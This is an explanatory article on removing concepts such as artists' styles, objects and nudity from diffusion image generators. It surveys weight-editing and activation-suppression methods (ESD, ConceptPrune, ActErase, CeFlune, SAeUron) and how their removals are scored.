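# Removing concepts from diffusion models by suppressing their activation patterns

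## What concept removal does and what it assumes

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means changing a trained image generator, or its computation while it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen target concept, such as an object, an artist's style or a kind of content like nudity. For example, given the prompt "a horse in the style of Van Gogh", a text-to-image generator draws a horse in thick, swirling brushstrokes. After a developer removes Van Gogh's style, the same prompt should still produce a horse, but in a different style. Everything else the model can draw should stay the same, so a prompt for a horse in the style of Picasso should give the same picture as before.

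Developers want to remove concepts from text-to-image models partly because the models learn from billions of pictures scraped from the internet, including pornography and violence, and can reproduce both. The models also draw copyrighted characters and imitate living artists on request, and some artists have sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much of the research on concept removal. Developers can retrain a model on cleaned data, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't remove the unwanted content completely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. The resulting model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the finished pictures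 takes much less computation, but a user who has downloaded the model can switch the filter off.

Some papers refer to all concept removal as machine unlearning. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept removal from unlearning in the strict sense, which undoes the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. A developer who wants to remove a style usually has no list of the images the model learned it from.

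### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over repeated denoising steps, often 50. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different image. Stable Diffusion has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. At each step, the U-Net uses those vectors and the current noisy image to predict the noise, and the program subtracts part of it. The U-Net has the same weights at every step. These steps work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels after the last step.

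The prompt reaches the picture through layers of the U-Net that compute cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=fW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

Here $f$ holds the image features, one vector per region, $c$ holds the text vectors, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each query and key vector. Cross-attention compares each region's query with every word's key and gives the region a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In a region that is becoming a horse's head, the value for "horse" usually gets a large weight. Only the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, act directly on the text vectors, so removal methods often edit them.

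One more piece of machinery matters, because removal methods borrow it. In classifier-free guidance the U-Net makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)],\qquad \alpha>1$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that a U-Net with weights $\theta$ predicts. The bracket is what the prompt contributes, and a typical $\alpha$ is 7.5.

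An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes on the way to its prediction. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method that turns down learned features of the image network, reads activations from cross-attention blocks whose output is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture. The activation at one layer, step and position is therefore a vector of 1,280 numbers, and a single block yields 256 such vectors per step, or 12,800 over a 50-step run. The method assumes that a concept such as Van Gogh's style is represented somewhere in these vectors.

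### Changing weights and changing activations

The best-known way to remove a concept ignores that question. Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), and it retrains some of the U-Net's weights. They begin from the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The starred weights $\theta^*$ belong to the original model and $c$ is now the target concept. The more strongly the original model associates an image with $c$, the less likely that image becomes, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

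$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;e_0-\eta\,(e_c-e_0)$$

where $e_0$ is the noise that the original model predicts in $x_t$ without a prompt, and $e_c$ the noise it predicts when the prompt is $c$. This is guidance with the sign flipped. At $\eta=1$ the new prediction for "Van Gogh" sits as far from the prompt-free prediction as the old one did, on the opposite side. In training, a frozen copy of the model supplies the right-hand side, and the loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared difference between the two sides. The method needs 1,000 small updates and the name of the concept, and no pictures.

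The target specifies the network's output but not how its internals should change. The only structural choice is which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect depends on the prompt. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and removes a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Developers want this for nudity, but when Gandikota and colleagues tried it on Van Gogh, it also removed traces of his style from many other styles.

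ESD also damages concepts it was not meant to remove, a problem that every later method tries to reduce. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove ten object classes, one per model, the share of target images that a classifier recognised fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised 54.2% of church images after removal, as the model tended to drop the crosses but keep the buildings. With nudity as the target, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced classification accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed 92% of cases but reduced accuracy by 34%.

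The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and edit the model's activations while it generates an image. At a chosen layer, extra code reads the activation, reduces the part associated with the target concept, and passes the result on. A developer can switch this on or off for each request and can inspect what the code is reducing. The drawback, as with the filter, is that anyone who has the weights can delete the extra code, whereas ESD's change is in the weights themselves. Unlike ESD, this method also requires knowing which part of the activation corresponds to the concept.

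### The locality assumption

Xie and colleagues write that removal methods typically assume concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, so that an edit can change one without affecting the others. For methods that work on activations, this assumption consists of three claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true.

A concept is *localised* if a few neurons, features, directions or layers represent it. It is *stable* if the same ones represent it across prompt wordings, contexts, seeds and denoising steps. It is *suppressible* if reducing their activation removes the concept without changing the rest of the image or any other concept.

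In symbols, write $a_{p,t}(y,s)$ for the activations at position $p$ and step $t$ when the model draws prompt $y$ from seed $s$. Let $S_c$ be a set of units or directions $v$ in those activations, and let its activity be the strongest response of any member at any position:

$$m_c(y,s,t)=\max_{v\in S_c,\;p}\;\langle v,\,a_{p,t}(y,s)\rangle$$

Let $G(y,s)$ be the finished image and $G_{-S_c}(y,s)$ the image that results when the code turns $S_c$ down. With $N$ for the number of units or directions available and $\tau_c$ for some threshold, the assumption reads:

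- Localised: some $S_c$ with $|S_c|\ll N$ satisfies $m_c(y,s,t)>\tau_c \iff c\in G(y,s)$ on the runs where the developer looked for it.
- Stable: the same $S_c$ and $\tau_c$ satisfy this for all $y$, $s$ and $t$.
- Suppressible: for all $y$ and $s$, $c\notin G_{-S_c}(y,s)$, and $G_{-S_c}(y,s)$ matches $G(y,s)$ in everything except $c$.

Taken literally, this assumption is very strict. The picture is pure noise at the first step, so the set is probably less active then than at the end. A method can work with a weaker assumption, for example by using a separate set for each step; Cywiński and Deja score their features step by step. But any weaker version needs a rule for finding the right set at the right moment, and the rule must hold for prompts that the developer never tried.

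The localisation claim is false if no small set of activations distinguishes pictures with the concept from pictures without it, so that a developer has to suppress a large part of the layer to remove the concept. The stability claim is false if a set found on one batch of prompts stays inactive under a paraphrase or a new seed even though the concept appears in the picture. The suppressibility claim is false if the set responds every time but the concept survives its suppression, because something else in the network can also produce it. It is also false if removing the concept damages other content. As a severe example of this last failure, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that sparse features locate an object reliably, but that intervening on them often pushes the activations outside their normal range and leaves severe visual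 artifacts.

The generated images alone often cannot show which claim has failed. If Van Gogh's style returns under a reworded prompt, the set may have been inactive, or it may have been active and correctly suppressed while the model produced the style through another route. Telling these cases apart requires checking the activations, and each needs a different fix. An inactive set calls for a search across more prompts, while a second route calls for a larger set or an intervention elsewhere.

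### The objection from context and sampling

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption most directly in *GrOCE*, a method that edits the prompt and leaves the image network unchanged. They write that existing run-time methods, among which they name UCE, SLD, RECE, SPEED and Forget-Me-Not, assume that concepts show up as "stable, locally suppressible activation patterns". In their view, activations depend heavily on context and sampling details, so a paraphrase, a prompt that combines several ideas or a small change to the denoising schedule can send the information along another path. A removal that works for one prompt would then fail for another.

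Han and colleagues' objection fits the methods they name less well than one would expect. UCE, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes it, recomputes the key and value matrices of cross-attention with a single least-squares formula. RECE alternates a similar edit with a search for text vectors that would still bring the concept back. Both change weights, as does Forget-Me-Not, which Cywiński and Deja class as fine-tuning of the attention layers. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works at run time, but on the noise prediction. It adds a third prediction, conditioned on a list of unwanted words, and steers away from it. None of these four methods looks for a set $S_c$ in the hidden layers and suppresses it during image generation. The objection applies more strongly to methods that do this by switching off neurons or sparse features.

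The passage doesn't test its objection either. Its one example is a UCE configuration that suppresses "violence" under one prompt template and "may fail" under a simple rephrasing, but it gives no count of rephrasings and no measured activations. Of the five methods it criticizes, Han and colleagues list only SPEED as a baseline in their own experiments. The phrase "alternative pathways" also covers both failures described above, the quiet set and the second route. The objection is therefore a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, because each denoising step works on the output of the previous step and a small early difference can grow.

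### How researchers score a removal

Most of the numbers in this field come from four measures, and each of them can reward a bad removal.

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for removing objects and styles, built from photographs of 20 kinds of object, with each photograph restyled in 60 artistic styles. Cywiński and Deja use 50 of the styles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and the styles. Three percentages describe the outcome of a removal. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted with the target concept that the classifier does not assign to it. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images of other concepts of the same type, such as other styles when the target is a style, that the classifier still gets right. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same measure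 for concepts of the other type, such as horses and dogs when the target is Van Gogh's style.

The retain accuracies are necessary because methods with similar unlearning accuracy can differ widely in what else they preserve. ESD and UCE have almost the same unlearning accuracy on styles, 98.58% and 98.40%, but ESD's retain accuracy is 80.97% on other styles and 93.96% on objects, compared with 60.22% and 47.71% for UCE. A method can still ruin pictures without lowering any of the three percentages. ESD reaches an unlearning accuracy of 92.15% on objects, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of the labels its pictures received instead were "Sea" and "Trees". The pictures showed no clear object, only something like waves or foliage, and each still counted as a successful removal. The retain accuracies do not correct for this because they come from prompts that leave the target out. The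 prompts are also uniform. Cywiński and Deja test with the template "An image of {object} in {style} style", so a high score is no evidence that a removal is stable across wordings.

The usual test for nudity is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), introduced by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It contains 4,703 prompts from real Stable Diffusion users, in seven categories ranging from hate to sexual content. Only 1.5% of the prompts count as toxic, yet the unmodified model produced inappropriate images 39% of the time across the whole set. Because the prompts' wording varies, I2P tests stability better than a fixed template does. The weak point is the detector. Researchers mostly use NudeNet, which finds exposed body parts, but they do not all count the same parts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. Gandikota and colleagues counted several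 classes of body part when they reported a drop from 796 images to 134 with ESD, and they noted a raised rate of false alarms for one of those classes. A detector also cannot distinguish a picture of a clothed person from one with no person in it. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), another method built on sparse features, reports that suppressing nudity can sometimes lead the model to avoid drawing people altogether, and all of those pictures would pass NudeNet.

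The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures general image quality. It uses a standard image classifier to compute features for a large batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, then compares the statistics of those features. Lower scores are better. Because FID describes whole batches, a few badly damaged images barely change it. It can also improve for reasons other than better image quality. ESD-u scored 13.68 on everyday captions, compared with 14.50 for the unmodified model, and Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this is because the reference photographs contain no nudity. Viewers may also disagree with FID. The strongest setting of SLD raised it from 14.43 to 18.76, yet 63.6% of judgements in a user study rated the images as good as the originals or better.

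The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and the score is the similarity between the vectors it assigns to the image and the text. Whether a high score is good depends on the prompt. On ordinary prompts, a high score means that the model still draws what the user asks for, though the measure is coarse. In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison, every version of the model scored between 0.158 and 0.160, and real photographs scored lower, at 0.156. On prompts that name the target, Han and colleagues count a lower score as better removal, but an image of random noise could also score very low.

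## Switching off the neurons that respond to a concept

The simplest way to act on the locality assumption is to find the neurons that respond to a concept and remove them. A neuron is a unit of a network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result, called its activation, to the next layer. If a small group of neurons produced Van Gogh's brushstrokes and did nothing else, a developer could delete the group without changing the rest of the generator.

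### ConceptPrune

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, tried switching off the neurons that respond to a concept in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They looked for these neurons in the feed-forward layers, which sit beside cross-attention in the U-Net and process each position of the picture separately. Each of the 16 layers has two weight matrices. The first turns the vector at a position into a longer list of neuron activations, and the second combines those activations into the layer's output. Language model researchers had already found neurons in such layers whose activity tracks particular tasks.

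The procedure starts with pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", which the model draws from the same seed. For each set of prompts, the program scores every weight in the second matrix:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight through which neuron $j$ affects output $i$, and $H_j$ collects that neuron's activations over all prompts and positions. A weight scores high if it is large and its neuron is active. The score comes from Wanda, which shrinks language models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores, because the model can do without them. ConceptPrune instead deletes weights with high scores.

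At a given denoising step, ConceptPrune selects a weight if its score on the Van Gogh prompts is in the top 2% among the weights that feed the same output and is higher than its score on the plain prompts. It merges the selections from the first 10 of the 50 steps and permanently sets those weights to zero. For nudity, Chavhan and colleagues used the top 1% and nine steps. The method involves no training. It removes individual connections rather than whole neurons, although the paper calls each weight a "weight neuron".

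The second condition only requires neuron $j$ to be more active with the concept than without it, by any margin, because the factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores and cancels. A neuron that helps to draw fur would meet this condition if it were slightly more active for a Van Gogh cat than for an ordinary one.

Chavhan and colleagues report that the selected weights make up less than 3% of the matrices they searched and about 0.12% of the whole model. These small shares are weaker evidence for localisation than they seem, because the cutoff largely determines them in advance. With a 2% cutoff, no step can select more than 2% of the weights. Stronger evidence is that deleting so few weights was enough to suppress a concept. When they removed ten object classes, one per model, a classifier recognised the target in 1.8% of images on average, compared with 2.7% for UCE. It still recognised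 80.4% of images of the other classes, about the same as UCE's 80.2%. On the I2P prompts, the number of images with nudity fell from 796 to 47. Removing an artist's style worsened general image quality, raising FID from 14.5 to 16.9 on average, compared with 15.9 for ESD.

### The neurons that ESD quietens

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, used a different comparison. They ran the same prompts through the original model and through a copy that ESD had already edited, and looked for the neurons whose activity had dropped most:

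$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z^{*}\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde z\rVert_1\big]$$

where $z^{*}$ is a neuron's map of activations across the picture in the original model and $\tilde z$ is its map in the edited one. A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer, so it has a value at every position. In each of 22 layers, Yang and colleagues treated the five neurons with the largest drop as concept neurons.

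They then tested the edited model with UnlearnDiff, a search program that puts a few extra tokens, or pieces of words, in front of a prompt and adjusts them until the removed concept returns. With these prompts, the concept neurons changed more than other neurons did, whether the target was nudity, Van Gogh's style or churches. Heat maps show individual neurons that are active in the original model, quiet after ESD, and active again when the optimised prompt brings the concept back.

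So ESD had left these neurons functional and had only stopped ordinary prompts from activating them. Its suppression failed under a strange prompt, and the same neurons were active when the concept came back, which partly supports the stability part of the locality assumption. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the concept returned by a second route. Yang and colleagues selected neurons that became inactive when the concept disappeared, and many of those would probably become active when it reappears, whether or not they cause it.

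Yang and colleagues tried deleting the concept neurons for nudity, removing from each layer the neuron that ESD had changed most. Nudity appeared less often with both ordinary and optimised prompts, but FID rose from 14.32 to 17.31. They suspect that the deleted neurons were also used for other concepts.

Their own method, P-ESD, therefore deletes weights, and it uses ESD's training objective to select them. Every weight gets a switch with a value between 0 and 1. Over 250 training steps, the program adjusts the switches to reduce ESD's loss, then sets to zero every weight whose switch ends at 0.5 or lower. For nudity, this deleted only 0.0012% of the weights, far fewer than ConceptPrune. The removal rate for nudity rose from 80% with ESD to 95% with P-ESD on ordinary prompts, and from 40% to 86% on prompts from UnlearnDiff. P-ESD's FID was 13.60. Results for objects were less consistent.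 With parachutes as the target, P-ESD did better than ESD against UnlearnDiff but worse against a second search program, P4D, where removal fell from 82% to 74%.

### Overwriting activations: ActErase

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, keep ConceptPrune's paired prompts and its focus on feed-forward layers, but leave the weights unchanged. Their program records activations for a prompt with the concept and for one without it, and computes an importance score for each activation in both cases. It marks an activation for replacement when

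$$M=(I_{\text{ref}}\ge\tau)\wedge(I_{\text{ref}}<I_{\text{con}})$$

where $I_{\text{con}}$ is the score with the concept and $I_{\text{ref}}$ the score without it. When a user later asks for a picture, the program overwrites the marked activations with stored averages from the concept-free runs:

$$x_{\text{new}}=M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x$$

ActErase gives the neurons values from an ordinary picture instead of zeros. Unlike ConceptPrune, it literally suppresses an activation pattern at run time.

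The threshold $\tau$ controls how much the program overwrites. By the formula, raising $\tau$ should mark fewer activations, but Sun and colleagues report that it increases overwriting. In practice, $\tau$ seems to set the fraction of activations to consider, starting with the highest-scoring. If so, the default of 0.01 would affect at most about 1% of all activations.

Their experiment with this threshold provides some of the better evidence for localisation. Without any intervention, 14.14% of the test images showed nudity, and FID was 17.00. At $\tau=0.01$, the rate fell to 1.9% and FID was 16.65. Doubling the threshold reduced nudity only slightly further, to 0.69%, but raised FID to 36.73. Overwriting all the activations in these layers eliminated nudity but raised FID to 84.57. Overwriting a small set of activations was therefore enough to remove most of the nudity, and overwriting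 more mainly damaged the images. The location also mattered. Across the I2P prompts, overwriting feed-forward activations cut the number of exposed body parts from 665 to 6, while the same settings in cross-attention left 206.

Sun and colleagues also ran ConceptPrune on the same tests, where it left 33 exposed body parts. When the targets were four object classes, a classifier recognised between 65% and 73% of images of other objects after ConceptPrune, and between 78% and 85% after ActErase. The ConceptPrune results were lower than those Chavhan and colleagues had found. ActErase also caused some damage, as removing churches reduced their recognition rate to 4.2% but raised FID from 17.00 to 24.83.

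### Borrowing from brain imaging: CeFlune

Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in a task by comparing a scan of a person doing the task with a scan of the same person at rest, a technique called functional localisation. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to image generators with a method called CeFlune, which uses the prompt "parachute" in place of the task and an empty prompt in place of rest.

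CeFlune's "Unit Neuron" is a whole linear module, meaning one weight matrix and everything it computes. It is coarse in the same way as a brain scan, which measures small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. At each denoising step, the program reduces a module's activity to one number, which measures how widespread and strong its output is compared with its input. This gives one curve over the steps for "parachute" and one for the empty prompt, each averaged over 60 seeds. If the two curves rise and fall together, the module is doing its usual work, so CeFlune selects the modules for which a rank correlation between the curves is not statistically significant.

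A weakness of this rule is that a module can fail to show a significant correlation either because it responds to parachutes or because both curves are noisy. A check by Li and colleagues suggests that noise matters. They selected modules for parachutes using fewer seeds and compared the results with the selection from all 60. The overlap (shared modules divided by all modules in either set) averaged 20% with one seed, 45% with 20 and 83% with 50. Some of the agreement at 50 seeds is automatic, since those seeds are most of the 60. The check shows that the selection becomes more stable as more seeds are averaged, but not whether a new set of 60 would give the same modules.

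To remove parachutes, CeFlune selects 6 modules, or 2.27% of those in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They contain 11.17 million parameters, about 1% of the model. ConceptPrune changes more modules (16, counted the same way) but only 0.99 million parameters. CeFlune retrains its modules instead of switching them off. The training runs for 600 steps, with a target similar to ESD's plus a term that pulls the modules' response to "parachute" towards their response to an empty prompt.

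Across six concepts, switching off the neurons raised the share of images in which a detector did not find the target from 14.2% to 96.8%, compared with 88.2% for ConceptPrune and 86.0% for ESD. The average CLIP score on everyday captions, which Li and colleagues multiply by 100, fell from 25.75 to 24.57, but removing parachutes lowered it much further, to 19.58. SAeUron removed every target but had the lowest average score in the comparison, 14.07.

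Two control experiments test separately how CeFlune chooses modules and what it does to them. In the first, Li and colleagues retrained randomly chosen modules the same way. Removal averaged 67.1% with an equal number of modules and 74.5% with roughly equal numbers of parameters. Choosing modules with the brain-imaging step therefore helps, but retraining removes most of a concept even when the modules are chosen at random. In the second, they kept CeFlune's choice of modules but set the weights to zero instead of retraining them. Removal fell to 87.5% and the CLIP score to 21.47. Replacing the modules' outputs with those from an empty prompt lowered both further, to 83.3% and 17.45. At this scale, switching off the modules that respond to a concept works worse than retraining them.

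### Removing five concepts at once

If every concept had its own neurons, a developer could remove several concepts together almost as easily as removing each alone. Li and colleagues tested CeFlune on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes. They identified the modules for each concept separately, combined them, and trained the combined set using the average of the five losses.

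| Concept | Removed alone | Removed with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| Church | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 99.0% | at least 89.5% |
| Garbage truck | 100% | at least 89.5% |
| Parachute | 100% | at least 89.5% |
| Average | 96.2% | 83.9% |

Li and colleagues do not explain the drop. A plausible explanation is that concepts share modules, so an update that removes parachutes from a module could partly undo the one that removes nudity from it. In a separate experiment, they located the modules for 40 concepts in seven categories and found considerable sharing. Different kinds of building used many of the same modules, but some pairs of concepts from different categories also overlapped, by up to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

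Explanations other than overlap between concepts fit the results of the five-concept test equally well. Averaging the losses gives each concept only a fifth of the weight in every update, which could leave the harder ones undertrained. Nudity and churches were also the hardest of the five when Li and colleagues removed each concept separately. Training for longer and comparing groups of concepts with high and low overlap would both help to distinguish these explanations. Even if overlap were confirmed, it would show only that the concepts share modules, and two concepts can share a module with millions of weights without sharing any neurons in it.

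ActErase handles several concepts by merging their masks. Sun and colleagues found that image quality changed little as they went from one object to ten. FID was 20.85 with one object and 21.13 with ten, and was lowest, at 20.10, with five. But they measured quality on everyday captions in this experiment, not whether all ten objects had been removed.

### When one neuron serves several concepts

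A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. If a neuron contributes to both Van Gogh's brushstrokes and the texture of wheat fields, deleting it affects both, however carefully its response to Van Gogh was measured. A neuron can therefore be perfectly localised and stable for the target concept but still unsuitable for suppression.

*Concept Acupuncturist* makes this objection to neuron-level selection in general and names ConceptPrune among its examples. Its main evidence is that existing methods often make images worse when they remove the target. This evidence is indirect, because image quality can fall for other reasons. For example, deleting a neuron that served only one concept could still give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The paper also shows the six most active sparse features in each of four cross-attention blocks for one picture,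 where features related to nakedness are strong in one block in particular. This suggests that nudity is concentrated in part of the network, but it doesn't show how many concepts any neuron serves.

The neuron-level papers contain more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues found that deleting whole concept neurons worsened FID by three points, while deleting weights chosen for the same purpose slightly improved it. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that removing English springer spaniels also removed a few related dog breeds. In another experiment, they deleted the weights that responded to "man" and "boy", or to "woman" and "girl", so that the model would draw the other gender. This worked in 87% of cases on average across 35 professions, but in some of the failures the person disappeared from the picture.

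Li and colleagues measured this kind of spillover for styles. After ConceptPrune removed Van Gogh, a classifier failed to find the requested style in 39.2% of images meant to imitate five other artists, compared with 6.2% for the original model. For five everyday objects, the failure rate barely changed, from 0.7% to 0.9%. The damage thus falls mostly on concepts close to the target. Neurons that encode properties several painters share, such as visible brushwork, would produce this pattern. That would be a milder problem than neurons that mix arbitrary concepts.

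Chavhan and colleagues have a reply to the objection. They reversed their second condition and deleted the high-scoring weights that were less active with the concept than without it. The object disappeared from the picture and Van Gogh's style remained, so they conclude that the weights for the style are separate from those for general content. The two groups can't overlap, because the rule assigns each weight to one or the other, but the opposite effects of deleting them are informative. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures without a success rate. It also compares a style with objects, so it doesn't address whether styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's share weights, and the spillover appears between styles.

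The other response is to change the intervention. A polysemantic neuron sends its activation through many separate weights, so ConceptPrune and P-ESD can cut some of its connections and keep others. ActErase gives the neuron an ordinary value instead of zero, and CeFlune retrains the modules so they can still serve other concepts. Li and colleagues argue for retraining because zeroing a shared module could harm every concept that uses it. All four methods reduce the side effects of deleting whole neurons, but they do so by giving up the idea that some neurons belong to one concept. When CeFlune removed Van Gogh's style, it still made the other artists' styles unrecognisable in 22.8% of images. *Concept Acupuncturist* proposes looking for concepts in the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which may combine the activity of many neurons, rather than in individual neurons.

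## SAeUron: suppressing sparse features in the image network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that can combine many neurons, so a concept can have its own feature even if every neuron that responds to it also responds to other things. Researchers had used SAEs mostly on language models before Cywiński and Deja presented SAeUron at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They train SAEs on activations from the image network, find the features most specific to a target concept, and reverse them while the model generates a picture.

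### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of 1,280 activations at one position of the picture and one denoising step. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations:

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Cywiński and Deja use 20,480 features, 16 times the length of $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ and multiplies the result by each row, which gives a large number when the vector matches what that feature detects. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. With $k=32$, about 0.16% of the features are active at any position. Simpler SAEs use ReLU, which sets only negative numbers to zero, so the number of active features varies.

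The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, one column of the decoder's matrix. Training keeps each direction at length 1, so $z_i$ is the distance that the feature moves the vector. The SAE learns its matrices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

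The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, with a small weight of $\alpha=1/32$, trains dead features by measuring how well they could do the reconstruction on their own. A feature is dead if it has not been active for the last 10 million training vectors. The training uses no labels for what the pictures contain, such as a cat. The SAE has to describe every vector with about 32 directions, so it can keep the error low only by learning directions that recur across many pictures.

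During training, the limit of 32 features is an average over a batch of 4,096 vectors, so a detailed patch can use more features and a plain background fewer. Cywiński and Deja found that their SAEs used more features near the centre of the picture, where the main object usually is.

When an activation is a sum of a few features, removing one should be clean, because deleting its term subtracts exactly $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. If one term represents Van Gogh's brushwork and others represent the horse and the field, a developer can delete the brushwork and keep the scene. Deleting a polysemantic neuron affects every concept the neuron helps represent.

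Even in theory, a change along one feature's direction also changes how well the vector matches some others, because the 20,480 directions can't all be perpendicular in a space of 1,280 dimensions. The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also applies SAEs to diffusion models, notes that it is hard to achieve low error with few active features. The SAEs of Cywiński and Deja leave 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Their pseudocode adds a correction after decoding that seems meant to restore this remainder, although the printed formula combines vectors of different lengths. If the code does restore the remainder, any part of the concept in it isn't suppressed, and if it doesn't, every picture loses some detail, whatever the prompt.

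### From activations to a list of features

SAeUron reads and edits the output of a single cross-attention block, so that block must matter for the concept. To choose it, Cywiński and Deja bypassed each block in turn, passing its input on unchanged, and compared the resulting images. Bypassing up.1.2 made the style disappear almost completely. Bypassing up.1.1 degraded objects more than bypassing any other block, but they remained visible. This suggests that styles are more localised than objects. The researchers trained one SAE on each of the two blocks, which took 59 hours for styles and almost 28 hours for objects on one graphics card.

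SAeUron trains a single SAE on vectors from every denoising step, treating each position as a separate example without its location. *SharedSAE* (2026) points out that this SAE does not receive the step number as an input. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, including a separate SAE for each step and one shared SAE that does receive the step number. In a shared SAE, a feature keeps the same direction at every step, but training does not require it to stay active throughout the run.

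To remove a concept $c$, the program needs two sets of activations, $\mathcal{D}_c$ from pictures that contain the concept and $\mathcal{D}_{\neg c}$ from pictures that don't. Let $\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D})$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ over a set $\mathcal{D}$. The program scores every feature at every step:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c)=\frac{\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D}_c)}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,\mathcal{D}_c)}-\frac{\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D}_{\neg c})}{\sum_j\mu(j,t,\mathcal{D}_{\neg c})}$$

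Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to prevent division by zero.) The subtraction ensures that a feature equally important in both sets scores about zero, however active it is.

Suppose that at some step a feature accounts for 25% of total activation in pictures with a cat and 1% in pictures without one. Its score is $0.25-0.01=0.24$. Real scores are much lower. *SAEmnesia* (2025), a later method, found a maximum of 0.0166 among SAeUron's features and attributes the low scores to feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features. The averages also include background patches, where even a perfect cat feature should be inactive, and this lowers its score.

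SAeUron first excludes dead features and the 1% of features that are active most often, because the frequently active ones probably aren't specific to one concept. From the rest, it selects the $\tau_c$ features with the highest scores at each step.

### Reversing a feature

While the model generates a picture, the program encodes the activation at each position, changes the selected features and decodes the result. The change to a selected feature is

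$$\hat z_i=\begin{cases}\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D}_c)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i>\mu(i,t,\mathcal{D})\\ z_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is both sets together and $\gamma_c$ is the negative multiplier, a number below zero that the developer chooses for each concept. The condition protects pictures, and parts of pictures, in which the feature is no more active than usual. A prompt for a sandwich should leave the cat feature below its average, and the program then changes nothing.

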